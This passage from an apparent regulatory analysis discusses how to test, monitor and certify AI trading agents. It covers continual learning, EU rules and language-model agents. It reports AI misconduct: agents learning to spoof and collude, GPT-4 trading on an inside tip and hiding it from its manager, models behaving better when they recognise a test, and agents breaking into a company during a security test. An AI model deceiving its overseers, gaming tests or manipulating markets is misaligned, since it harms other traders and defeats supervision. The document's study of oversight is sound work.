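A firm that failed the test because the simulator was unrealistic would need a way to appeal. It could submit real order data showing that traders don't react as the simulated ones did, and the laboratory would rerun the disputed days with corrected reactions. Appeals would also improve the simulator, because firms have private records of large orders and researchers don't.

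### Venue tests and the Moscow trials

The conformance tests that exchanges run today check only whether a firm's software can connect, place and cancel orders, and handle rejections in the way the exchange's systems expect. A spoofing agent would pass, because it has to do all of this correctly in order to spoof. Engineers have tried to go further. *Reference test harness for algorithmic trading platforms* (Ushakov, Itkin and Lukina) presents a standard set of testing tools, but also reports little progress towards commonly accepted methods.

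In 2026, the Moscow Exchange ran a competition for AI agents that resembled an outside examination in several respects. According to the Russian business daily Ведомости's *На Мосбирже прошли первые тесты торгов ИИ-агентами* (2026), 340 teams applied and the exchange admitted 50. Each received one million virtual roubles to trade 20 stocks. The teams adjusted their agents until 27 May. According to ПРАЙМ's *Мосбиржа тестирует инфраструктуру для участия ИИ-агентов в торгах* (2026), they could make no changes from 28 May to 10 June. At the start of June, 38 agents were trading. Afterwards, a jury was to check whether the teams had followed the trading rules, and the exchange's AI office was to audit how they had built their agents.

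In virtual trading analysed by the Moscow Exchange, the AI agents that traded the most had the largest losses, according to Ведомости's *Мосбиржа проанализировала работу ИИ-агентов на виртуальных биржевых торгах* (2026). One agent made nearly 7,700 trades worth 1.8 billion virtual roubles, 1,800 times its starting capital, and lost much of that capital to fees. The best teams' agents read more than 30 news sources, so a laboratory with only a simulated order book could not have tested them properly.

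The finding most relevant to a design duty is that one project in five had risk controls with no effect on what the agent did. The lowest-ranked agent had a well-written risk module that the exchange described as decorative. A supervisor who had only read the documentation might have approved it, which is a good reason to run agents as well as inspect them.

The Moscow Exchange's competition for AI agents did not test for misconduct. Коммерсантъ's *Мосбиржа протестировала торги с участием ИИ-агентов* reports that, according to the exchange's head of AI, the exchange recorded the agents' profits and learned what data and infrastructure developers need. The exchange's list of risky behaviour included excessive trading and missing loss limits, but not spoofing or collusion. Even if it had looked for spoofing and found none in 14 days, that would have ruled out only spoofing on more than about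 19% of days. Ведомости's *Мосбиржа будет следить за манипулированием рынком с помощью ИИ* reports that the exchange plans to search for manipulation separately, by using AI to analyse real trades.

The exchange also intends to build a system for verifying agents. On 30 November, Коммерсантъ's *Мосбиржа и АФТ проведут пилот по разработке стандартов для ИИ-агентов на инвестрынке* (2026) reported that the exchange will run a pilot with the FinTech Association, an industry body, on common standards for how investors' agents interact safely with the exchange and brokers. Either project could include an adversarial test, since the exchange has already shown that it can freeze agents and run them outside their developers' control.

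### What a pass could certify

An accurate certificate for the agent in the test plan would identify the frozen policy and the simulator version, and state that the agent committed no measured violation in 300 days of each of the four scenarios. It could add that this rules out violation rates above 1% in those scenarios with 95% confidence. It could not state that the agent is incapable of spoofing, because the agent might still spoof in a situation outside those scenarios. It also would not cover a share with a very different order book, or several copies of the agent trading at once.

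A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Using the saved random numbers, a supervisor could repeat the day of the violation exactly, show the firm the bid, and rerun the day with the bid hidden from the other traders. The firm might argue that real traders would have ignored the bid, but the reruns would still show that its agent posted a bid that loses money unless it misleads someone.

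## Controlling what the agent learns after deployment

Passing an adversarial test certifies only the stored copy of the policy that the laboratory ran. Once the agent is trading, continual learning from live data may change its policy. The certificate can also go out of date even if the policy stays the same.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Effect on the policy | What the firm's change log shows |
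|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The firm retrains the agent every month on the latest 60 days of order data | Changes in one step | A new version with a date |
| Online learning | The agent adjusts its policy after every live fill | Changes continuously | Thousands of tiny changes that no person made |
| Recalibration of inputs | The firm updates the volatility estimate that it feeds to the agent | None, but the agent may act differently on the new numbers | A changed setting |
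| A changed market | A rival installs a new agent | None | Nothing |

A change in the market can matter as much as retraining. Suppose a frozen policy spoofs on 1% of days when the order book is thin. If the book is thin on one day in 100, the policy spoofs on one day in 10,000. If other firms then leave the market and the book becomes thin on one day in ten, the same policy spoofs on one day in 1,000.

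FMSB describes two hypothetical cases of learning after deployment. In one, a currency dealer's pricing and risk models update from live market, position and execution data. In the other, corporate-bond market makers learn from their own fills, and one could mistake a price movement it caused for a signal and trade faster. Professional desks rarely allow agents this much autonomy, so scheduled retraining and recalibration are probably the more common problems today.

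### How an agent that passed can drift

The spoofer in the first example made $16 when other traders believed its false bids and lost $8 when they ignored them. If traders in the test market believed false bids a quarter of the time, spoofing would lose $2 on average, so an agent that had learned this would not spoof and would pass the test.

Several rivals then install programs that read the order book, and false bids start to work 60% of the time. A spoof now earns 16 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.4, or $6.40 on average. An agent that learns online still tries an unpromising action now and then, in case conditions have changed. To keep the sum short, treat the whole spoof as a single action that the agent tries once a day. After each try, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result:

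new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

The estimate starts at −$2.00 and rises on average to −$1.16, then −$0.40, then +$0.28. By the third day, spoofing looks better than doing nothing, and the agent begins to do it regularly. Chance could shorten this to two days or extend it to weeks.

An agent can drift into a collusive spread in much the same way. Suppose a market maker passed its test against rivals that always undercut it, and learned to quote a two-cent spread, which earns $500 a day. Its live rival copies whatever spread the agent quoted the day before. If the agent tries four cents, it earns nothing on the first day, because the rival is still quoting two, and $1,500 every day after that. Over ten days it makes $13,500 instead of $5,000. Tran and Yu's pricing agent learned to keep its price high against a scripted rival of this kind.

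If the firm then retests the agent against the original opponents, the agent may well pass, because it can still quote two cents against rivals that undercut it.

### What triggers a new test under the EU trading rules

RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), applies several duties to changed algorithms as well as new ones. A "substantial update" needs the same testing method and sign-off as a first deployment. The firm must run further tests after "substantial changes" to the trading system or to its access to a venue. It must also recheck that its software works with the venue's systems before any "material update", or when the venue materially changes those systems. Before the firm makes a material change to a live system, a designated person must review it in depth proportionate to the size of the change.

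RTS 6 does not define "substantial" or "material". ESMA treats the two terms as equivalent and applies them to any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include retraining, new decision rules, new order types, new instruments or venues, changed risk limits and a replacement data feed.

This definition works well for scheduled retraining, which produces one new version that the firm can test, but poorly for online learning, where any update may alter behaviour. If the firm applied the definition literally, an agent that updates after each of 1,000 daily fills would need 1,000 approvals a day. RTS 6 also requires the firm to record who made each material change, but in online learning no person makes the change.

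Whether recalibration triggers a new test can depend on which earlier version the firm compares the agent with. Suppose the firm raises the agent's maximum order size by 2% a week and tests again only after a change of more than 5%. If it compares each version with the previous week's, it never retests, although the limit is 2.8 times as high after a year. If it compares each version with the last one tested, it retests in the third week, when the increase passes 5%. ESMA warns that small changes can accumulate but doesn't specify which version to compare with. A design duty should require comparison with the last tested version.

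A rival's new agent triggers no duty under these rules, because ESMA's examples all concern the firm's own systems, suppliers and access. The firm might notice the new agent's effect at its annual validation, which could be up to twelve months later.

### The AI Act's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover trading, but they deal with continual learning more directly. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

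According to an explanatory passage on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system counts as new when a change may affect its compliance or when its intended purpose changes. The passage also limits the exception to planned changes that the original assessment covered. A provider that only announced "the system will learn from use" would not meet this condition.

The line between substantial and routine changes to an AI system is uncertain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the research body Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. The employer may retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change its relative accuracy across demographic groups, or change the scoring weights without altering the code or training data. CERRE does not classify either case as clearly substantial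 or clearly routine. Article 96 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the question, which CERRE said in June were still in preparation.

CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A trading firm with the same choice would want to declare as many future changes as possible. Declaring only a procedure, such as "We will retrain weekly on the latest 60 days", would allow any policy that the procedure produced. A supervisor can check a commitment about conduct, such as "The agent will never bid for more than 500 shares while it has an offer in the book".

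Testing declared bounds can require a lot of simulation. If the agent may change ten settings, each between a minimum and a maximum, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of extremes. Running the 1,200-day test on each would take about 1.2 million simulated days, and the worst conduct might still occur between the extremes. A firm could realistically declare two or three adjustable settings, but not the thousands of numbers inside a neural network.

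The test of intended purpose is also hard to apply to a learning agent. If a market-making agent learns to run a pump-and-dump, its purpose has changed in practice, though nobody at the firm decided to change it. CERRE raises a similar problem with general-purpose agents and finds one of the Act's provisions poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

Azzutti (2024) argues in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* that the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements are potentially superior to those of MiFID II. For continual learning, that seems right where changes are planned, since RTS 6 has no procedure for approving them in advance. But a design duty should not copy the Act's treatment of existing systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, in December 2027 or August 2028, fall under them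 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under a similar clause for trading, a firm could argue that an agent that had learned continuously for years still had its original design.

### Four options, from strict to lenient

**Freezing the policy.** The firm deploys the tested copy and never changes it. A frozen market maker can still widen its quotes when it observes higher volatility, but it can't learn a relationship that was absent from its training, even if the market changes. Suppose it quotes a two-cent spread and trades 50,000 pairs a day, and its cost per pair rises from one cent to 2.5 cents for a reason it can't observe. It keeps quoting two cents and loses half a cent per pair, or $250 a day, until the firm switches it off.

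**Updating only after a new test.** The firm may retrain the agent, but each new version must pass the test before it trades. If the test takes two weeks, the agent's policy is always at least two weeks old, which matters most just after a market has changed. Under the 1,200-day plan, monthly retraining would require 14,400 simulated days a year, and daily retraining would require 300,000. As with retakes, each extra test also gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. The rule would need an exception that lets a firm cut its order sizes or stop trading immediately, without waiting for a test.

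**Learning within declared bounds.** The software discards any update that would take the agent outside limits that the firm declared and tested. The agent can then adapt within minutes, but it is likely to reach the limits in a crisis, when adapting would be most valuable. The limits may also allow abuses that need no unusual orders.

**Free learning with monitoring and rollback.** The agent learns without limits, and if a monitor raises an alarm, the firm's systems automatically restore the last tested version. This option costs the firm least in ordinary trading, but other traders bear the losses until the alarm. Rollback is also harder than reloading a file:

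- The old policy inherits the new one's holdings. If the agent was halfway through a pump-and-dump, the restored version may have thousands of shares to sell and no training in how to do it.
- Learning has to stop as well. In the spoofing example, the restored agent would otherwise relearn the spoof in about three days.
- The firm must remove the recent trades from its training data, or the next retraining may teach the agent the same thing.

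No single option suits all four kinds of change. A new test suits retraining, because retraining produces a separate version and usually isn't urgent. Declared bounds suit recalibration, which changes only a few settings. Online learning is the hardest to justify, and a cautious rule would allow it only within tested bounds and with a monitor running.

### Triggers that a supervisor could measure

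A rule could define a material change by numbers. One candidate is the distance between the tested policy and the current one. The firm stores, say, 10,000 market situations, runs both policies on each, and compares the probabilities they give to every action a:

D = ½ × Σₐ |P_new(a) − P_old(a)|

Suppose the tested policy posts a large bid with probability 1%, sells with probability 60% and waits with probability 39%, while the current policy's probabilities are 11%, 55% and 34%. Then D is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.10. If the policy changes this way in one situation in 100 and stays the same in the rest, the average D is only 0.001. A limit on the average could miss the change, so the rule should also limit D in the situations where it is largest. A large D shows only that the agent has changed, possibly for the better, and D is always zero for a frozen policy.

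Changes in the cancellation pattern can reveal a problem even when the agent's policy is frozen. The firm could track how often the agent cancels a large bid within a second of selling. But legitimate cancellations also rise on volatile days, so any trigger based on this rate needs to allow for volatility.

A rise in the detector's average score is a more direct sign of misconduct, but it misses whatever the detector misses. None of the three signals would reliably catch a collusive spread. To detect one, the firm could track regret over the past month.

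### False alarms and days of delay

Suppose the tested agent cancels 40% of its large bids within a second of selling, with a standard deviation of five percentage points from day to day. It then drifts into spoofing, and the average rises to 50%. A false alarm stops the agent for a day and costs the firm $500. Each day of spoofing costs other traders $2,000. If the agent drifts once in a year of 250 trading days, the results are as follows, assuming that days are independent and follow a normal distribution:

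| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Average trading days until the drift triggers an alarm | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day above 50% | 5.7 | 2 | $6,800 |
| One day above 55% | 0.34 | 6.3 | $12,800 |
| One day above 60% | 0.01 | 44 | $87,900 |
| Weekly average above 47% | 0.04 | 5.5 | $11,000 |

The weekly average beats the 55% rule on both measures because averaging five days removes much of the noise. The figure of 5.5 days assumes the drift starts on a Monday. But with these costs, the most sensitive rule is the cheapest overall, despite nearly six false alarms a year.

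The firm would prefer the 60% rule because that rule's false alarms would cost about $4 a year, other traders would bear the losses from the delay, and the firm would keep the profits from spoofing in the meantime. The supervisor should therefore set the threshold, or at least approve it. The choice is harder for a firm that runs the agent in 20 shares with a separate monitor for each, because the 50% rule would then produce 114 false alarms a year.

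Slow drift can defeat all four rules if the firm keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the cancellation rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day and the monitor compares each day's rate with the average of the previous 60 days. The rate is then only about three points above that average, however far it has risen. Here too, the firm should compare the agent with the tested version.

### When no agent has changed

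CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor releases a routine update, covered by a plan it declared in advance, that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested them on, and the ward alarms may become less reliable. The risk to patients has changed, even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

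The same thing can happen in a market, even without an update. Suppose an agent learned before its test to hold a four-cent spread against any rival that copies it. It passes because all its opponents in the laboratory undercut it. Another firm's agent, which copies the last spread it saw, also passes. When both agents begin to quote the same share, the spread settles at four cents, even though both policies are frozen and either agent could pass its own test again.

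The hospital at least chose all four systems and can ask the vendors about them. A trading firm doesn't choose its rivals, and competitors that told each other how their agents set prices could make collusion easier. An independent laboratory that already held frozen copies of the agents could run them together without showing one firm's policy to another. Thirty certified agents form 435 pairs, and testing every pair under the 1,200-day plan would take 522,000 simulated days. They also form 4,060 groups of three, so the laboratory would need to know which combinations to test.

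Exchanges could supply that information, since they can see which firms quote in the same share. An exchange could alert the laboratory when spreads stay wide although costs have not risen, or when several agents repeatedly withdraw their quotes within the same second. FMSB warns that similarly built agents could withdraw together and cause sharp, short-lived price movements. After an alert, the laboratory would run only the agents involved. If those agents kept learning while they traded, their owners would first have to submit current copies.

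A regret audit of either firm's live trading could also reveal collusion, since each agent has a regret of $500 a day, like the market makers in the earlier example. No comparable single-firm measure exists for agents that withdraw together.

Even after the laboratory identifies the combination, it is unclear which firm should change its agent, since neither has broken a duty to test or report changes. A rule could make every certificate conditional on the other agents in the market and let the supervisor suspend the combination. Both firms would then have to quote under temporary limits until one submitted an agent that passed testing against the other firm's agent.

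## Agents built on language models the firm did not train

The duties described so far assume that the deployer, or a supplier working for it, trained the agent to trade. But the agents that retail brokers offer run on language models that other companies trained for general use. A broker that uses such a model can't change the reward or examine the data used to train it, and can usually use the model only by sending text to the developer's computers.

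### What the deployer still controls

The agents that Nandi and colleagues tested show how the parts fit together. Every 60 seconds, a program sent the model its instructions, the order book, its open orders, its fills and the reasons for any rejections. The model replied with a list of orders, and the program passed them to a simulated exchange. In a live version of this arrangement, the deployer would control:

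- which model the agent uses and, if the developer allows it, which version
- the instructions
- the tools and permissions, meaning the functions the model can call, such as placing an order or searching the news
- the memory, meaning the notes that the agent carries from one call to the next
- fine-tuning, which is extra training on the firm's own examples, if the developer offers it or the firm can download the model
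- the order gateway
- the logs of what went into the model and what came out

The table matches the earlier duties to these controls.

| Duty on a firm that trains its agent | Closest equivalent here | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise misconduct in the reward | Fine-tuning with a reward the firm chooses | Partial, and none if the firm cannot fine-tune |
| Find out which abuses the training market rewards | None | No equivalent |
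| Keep copies of the agent from training together | None | No equivalent |
| Mask forbidden actions | Withhold the tool or reject the call | Full |
| Run a shield and gateway controls | The same controls | Full |
| Test adversarially | The same simulated market | Partial, because the model may recognise the test and the firm may be unable to repeat a run exactly |
| Freeze the tested policy | Fix the model version, instructions and memory | Partial, because the developer controls the version |

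Fine-tuning gives a firm back some control over the reward. Tran and Yu trained small downloadable models by reinforcement learning on a single server, which a trading firm could also do. But the new reward only adjusts a model that someone else has already trained. *The Agentic Regulator* warns that fine-tuning financial models increases safety risks and the chance of leaking sensitive data.

Restricting an agent's tools is more dependable, and it matters most for tools that send messages. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could write to each other. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) cites work by Byrd in which a trading agent used a language model to influence the traders it dealt with. A rule could forbid trading agents from posting messages or contacting other traders, and a supervisor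 could check each agent's list of tools.

### How much the instructions matter

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early demonstration of misconduct by a trading agent. GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio while receiving messages that urged it to get better results. It often traded on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. Developers have replaced that model several times since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

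Instructions can also affect conduct even when they contain no pressure. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next call. Both versions of the instructions told it to maximise long-run profit. One added that it should avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

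Across 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level. The reminder about profitability led to the higher prices, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The other version averaged a price of 1.69, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. The difference did not come from what the agents knew, since agents with either version answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more.

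Fish and colleagues also told the agents that early profit is better than late profit. This is like lowering the discount factor of a reinforcement learning agent, which should make collusion less attractive. But the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the model think about it more.

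Another experiment did lower prices, by telling agents to maximise profit over a short horizon rather than a long one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave these instructions to pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Long-horizon pairs priced 22% above the competitive level, while short-horizon pairs priced at about that level. They also found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

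Nandi and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to a market-making task. With no other controls in place, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with its own quotes in 10 of 30 sessions without the reminder and in 2 of 30 with it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, traded about a fifth less with the reminder, which had no detectable effect on its few violations. Since the self-match block at the gateway prevents every trade between an agent and its own quotes, a firm shouldn't rely on an instruction where a hard constraint is available.

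A supervisor can read an agent's instructions in a few minutes, but she can't predict from them how the agent will trade. It would therefore make more sense to treat a change of wording as a change to the agent, which requires a new test. A list of forbidden phrases would be of little use. Testing every change would be difficult for a retail broker, because its customers write part of the instructions. The broker could test a sample of typical requests, but not every sentence that 150,000 customers might type.

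The agent's notes need the same treatment. When Fish and colleagues replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Testing an agent with empty notes is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave after a year of trading. Banning agents from keeping notes would hurt their pricing. In a separate experiment with a single seller, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes and in only 6 of 12 without them.

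### Whether newer models collude or manipulate

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the instructions that had led to the highest prices. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. They did not test the other instructions, so the evidence that small changes in wording matter this much comes from the older model.

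Tran and Yu found less collusion when they ran the same setup with GPT-5.2. Only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. But their sessions were shorter, and prices in two were still falling at the end. Still, GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's forced 10% price cut, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about a third of it.

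In a simulated trading market, they tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, without instructing them to punish rivals, and found no such retaliation. None of the models earned more than competitive profits. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level, but some weaker models barely adjusted their orders to the amount of other trading in the market. Qwen3-8B followed much the same rule in thin and deep markets, so it looked highly competitive in a thin market and more restrained than a cartel in a deep one. Anyone who ran an adversarial test in only one kind of market could easily misjudge such an agent.

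Even the units in a prompt can affect how an agent behaves. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, which should make no difference to a rational seller, six of seven pricing agents changed their conduct relative to the competitive level. A firm that switched its data feed from dollars to cents could therefore need to test its agent again.

The evidence on manipulation is more reassuring but more limited. Neither Claude model set off a spoofing alert in Nandi and colleagues' 1,680 sessions. But each session lasted only 12 minutes, the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and Sonnet's 240 sessions used only 15 different market paths. The study's alert rules also missed the spoofing schedules that an automated search found.

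Studies of whole markets differ on how well language models trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept share prices closer to fundamental value than people do in similar experiments. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), auction prices settled at the competitive level less reliably when the traders were language models than when they were people. So a firm can't assume that a model that behaves well in one type of market will behave well in another.

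### When the developer changes the model

A developer can replace a model, adjust its safety filters or change how the model runs on the developer's computers. These changes don't alter the firm's own code or instructions, so the firm's change log doesn't record them. A new model would probably count as a material change under RTS 6, but the firm can't retest its agent if it doesn't know the model has changed.

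The best protection is to use a fixed version of the model. Fish and colleagues, for example, ran their main experiment on a single dated release of GPT-4. A fixed version is available only until the developer withdraws it. A firm that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely, but may have to accept a less capable model.

A firm can also check for changes by sending the model the same market situations every morning. Suppose the tested agent posted a large bid in 1% of its replies, and an update raises this to 3%. By the formula used earlier for reruns, the number of calls needed to detect the difference is

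n = 9 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 655

Nandi and colleagues paid $18.60 for about 20,000 calls, so 655 calls would cost around 60 cents at the same average price. Larger models with extended reasoning would cost more. The check would reveal a change only after the agent had started trading with it, and it could miss changes that appear only in situations outside the sample.

Hosted models also make violations harder to reproduce. Tran and Yu sent identical requests with identical random seeds to OpenAI's models and got the same action in only 23% to 45% of cases, compared with 94% to 98% for models they ran on their own server. A supervisor who replays the day of a violation may therefore see the agent act differently, and would have to compare averages over many runs.

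### When the model recognises the test

A language model receives information about its situation as text, and details in that text can reveal that a market is simulated. The company name may be invented, there may be no news, or 300 days may all begin with the same order book. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured violation rate will be too low.

Let p be the agent's violation rate when it does not suspect a test, and r the share of test days on which it recognises the test and behaves well. Then

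measured rate = (1 − r) × p

In the earlier test plan, 300 clean days ruled out measured rates above 1%. If the model recognises half the test days, the same result rules out only live rates above 2%. If it recognises nine in ten, the limit rises to 10%, and if it recognises them all, the test rules out nothing. *The Agentic Regulator* names the most serious version of this problem, deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its misalignment from its testers. The size of r for current models in simulated markets is uncertain.

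The wording of a test can also make it measure something other than what the tester intended. Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet outright to design spoofing schedules that would escape the alert rules, and it declined in all 240 rounds. This shows that the model refuses an open request to cheat, but not what it would do if a firm told it only to make money in a market where false bids are profitable.

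A firm can look for signs that a model recognises tests by running the same simulated days twice and telling the model in one run that the market is a simulation. If the model behaves differently in the two runs, its belief about whether it is being tested affects its conduct. If it behaves the same, it may have recognised both runs as simulations.

The firm can also feed the agent live market data while blocking its orders before they reach the exchange. Other traders can't react to the blocked orders, so the firm can't learn whether a spoof would have earned money. But it can count how often the agent posts and cancels large bids, and compare that with the agent's behavior in the simulator. The connection must carry data only to the agent, and the firm must isolate its test market from real systems. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the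 company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

### When many firms use the same model

Agents that two firms train separately may behave differently, but if both firms rent the same language model, their agents are nearly the same. The agents can then make the same mistake or sell at the same moment without any contact between the firms.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often models made the same errors on 50 forecasting questions. The average correlation ρ (rho) was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

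N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Ten copies of one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, since even a million copies of one model would be equivalent to only about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.68). These figures come from answers to questions, not trades, so actual orders could be more or less correlated.

A rule requiring firms to use different developers might not keep their agents from erring together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company.

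Differences between agents do seem to weaken collusion, but only some of them. Keppo and colleagues varied one feature at a time in their pricing market:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical agents with a long horizon | 22% |
| One with a long horizon, one with a short horizon | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
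| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Four identical agents | 11% |
| Five identical agents | 3% |

Two agents built on different sizes of the same model colluded almost as much as identical agents, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. A rule that counted two sizes of one model as diverse would therefore achieve little. The number of competitors affected collusion more, which suggests that the risk is greatest in thinly traded shares with two or three market makers. But these agents were selling goods, and nobody has shown that the same numbers apply to an order book.

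Firms can't easily avoid their rivals' models, because they don't know which ones their rivals use. A model's developer can see who calls it but not which orders reach an exchange, and the exchange can't see which model is behind each order. If each order included a field naming the model, the exchange could check whether agents built on the same model are withdrawing together or keeping spreads wide.

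### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

The EU AI Act already places some duties on developers of general-purpose models. These duties apply even when the model is used for trading, which is not on the Act's high-risk list. A developer must give companies that build on its model a description of its intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must also document what the model is designed to optimise for, but it has to give this document only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities that request it. These provisions therefore give a trading firm no right to the information closest to a reward function. The firm would also learn little about spoofing from that information, because the developer trained the model for general use.

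European rules on outsourced technology hold a trading firm responsible for an algorithm it buys. Besides the contract terms that ESMA expects, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on financial firms' technology, requires contracts for critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. But even with full access to a model's parameters, an auditor couldn't tell from them whether the model will spoof. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms deploying these models understand their workings no better than researchers do.

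More useful contract terms would cover things the developer can actually deliver:

- a fixed version for at least as long as the firm needs to test its successor
- advance notice of any change to the model, its filters or the way it runs
- the same version for testing as for live trading
- prompt warning when another customer finds that the model manipulates or colludes

A large broker might obtain these terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract. A legal duty on developers would protect both. The duty could cover only customers who declare that they use the model for trading, so that the developer would not have to freeze versions for everyone.

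The CFTC's chairman has raised questions about registering developers. Registration would give a supervisor someone to ask for documents and to notify about a dangerous version, but it is difficult to decide who the developer is. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building an agent with Anthropic's coding tool and running it on prediction markets. Anthropic trained the model that wrote the code, but the hydrologist designed the trading system, and a regulator could easily overlook him.

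He proposes registering every autonomous trading system, whatever its size, and requiring AI companies to monitor and disclose how much their models are used for trading. The disclosure duty looks more practical, since a few companies hold the data. But their figures would leave out trading done with downloaded models, and a request for trading advice can look much like a request from an automated trader.

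### Whether to hold a firm to what it cannot inspect

The argument for holding the deploying firm responsible is that the firm chose the model, wrote the instructions and keeps the profits. It can also decline to use a model it can't test well enough. If renting a model reduced a firm's duties, firms would have a reason to rent instead of training their own. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" at an antitrust conference in 2026, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote.

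Fish and colleagues describe merchants who each use a language model in good faith. One asks the model whether it would collude and is told that it would not. The merchants' agents may still keep prices high together. The merchants could not have discovered this by reading the instructions, and a duty to correct the model's training would require something only the developer can do. Hall (2026) makes a related point about securities law, which often assumes that an identifiable person stayed in control of the conduct. With these agents, the deployer and the developer each control part of it.

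The disagreement is mainly about whether the deployer can prevent the harm from outside the model. It can clearly prevent trades with its own quotes by using a simple block at the gateway. It can prevent some spoofing with a shield and find more with tests. It has much less control over collusion, since every quote may be lawful and the cause may be a model that its rivals also use.

A reasonable division of duties would follow these differences. The deployer would be fully responsible for tools, gateway controls and testing, and would have to stop using a model that fails. The developer would have to provide stable versions, give notice of changes and warn about known misconduct. Neither should escape responsibility by showing that the other had also failed. The supervisor would have to deal with alignment between firms itself, because only it could combine the developers' records with those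 of the exchanges.

This division doesn't cover a retail customer who connects her own agent to a brokerage account. She is not a firm, and she can't be expected to run 1,200 days of simulation. The broker may not know which model she uses or when she changes its instructions. But it sees every order before the exchange does, so its remaining practical duties are to limit those orders and to monitor activity across all its customers' accounts, including checking for many agents posting and cancelling similar orders at the same time.

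## Proving compliance to a supervisor

A firm may truthfully report that it penalised spoofing in training, limited its agent's orders and tested the result, but a supervisor who wasn't there can check that report only against the firm's files, the exchange's records and whatever she can rerun herself.

### What each piece of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it proves | How it could mislead | Whether a supervisor could reproduce it |
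|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Which results counted as gains and losses in training | The same code can produce an honest agent or a spoofer | She can run the code but can't derive the policy from it |
| Action limits | Which orders the system should block | Staff may be able to switch off or override a limit | Yes, by sending forbidden orders to a test copy of the gateway |
| Training-market configuration | Which reactions the agent could have learned from | The firm may also have trained the agent elsewhere | Yes, with the simulator and its random numbers |
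| Training logs | How the policy developed, if they are complete | The firm may leave out runs | Yes, but a full rerun costs as much as the original training |
| Fingerprint of the deployed policy | That the tested file and the installed file are identical | Another file may be sending the orders | Yes, in seconds |
| Test results | How one version behaved in the tested scenarios | The firm may report only its best attempt | Yes, with the frozen copy and the simulator |
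| Live order records | What the agent sent and traded | Honest and dishonest traders can send identical orders | The exchange has its own copy |

Action limits are the easiest item to check by experiment. If the documents state a cap of 1,000 shares, the supervisor can try an order for 1,001. Supervisors are more likely to give too much weight to the reward code than to any other item.

### Why the reward code does not reveal the policy

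The reward code shows only the immediate reward for an action. For a false bid of 5,000 shares, it would show a message charge of perhaps one cent. The $16 profit that makes the bid worth posting depends on how other traders react, which the simulator determines.

Three of Byrd's agents learned from the same kind of profit reward, but only the unconstrained one scored high on his spoofing detector. A supervisor who read only the reward code could not have identified that agent.

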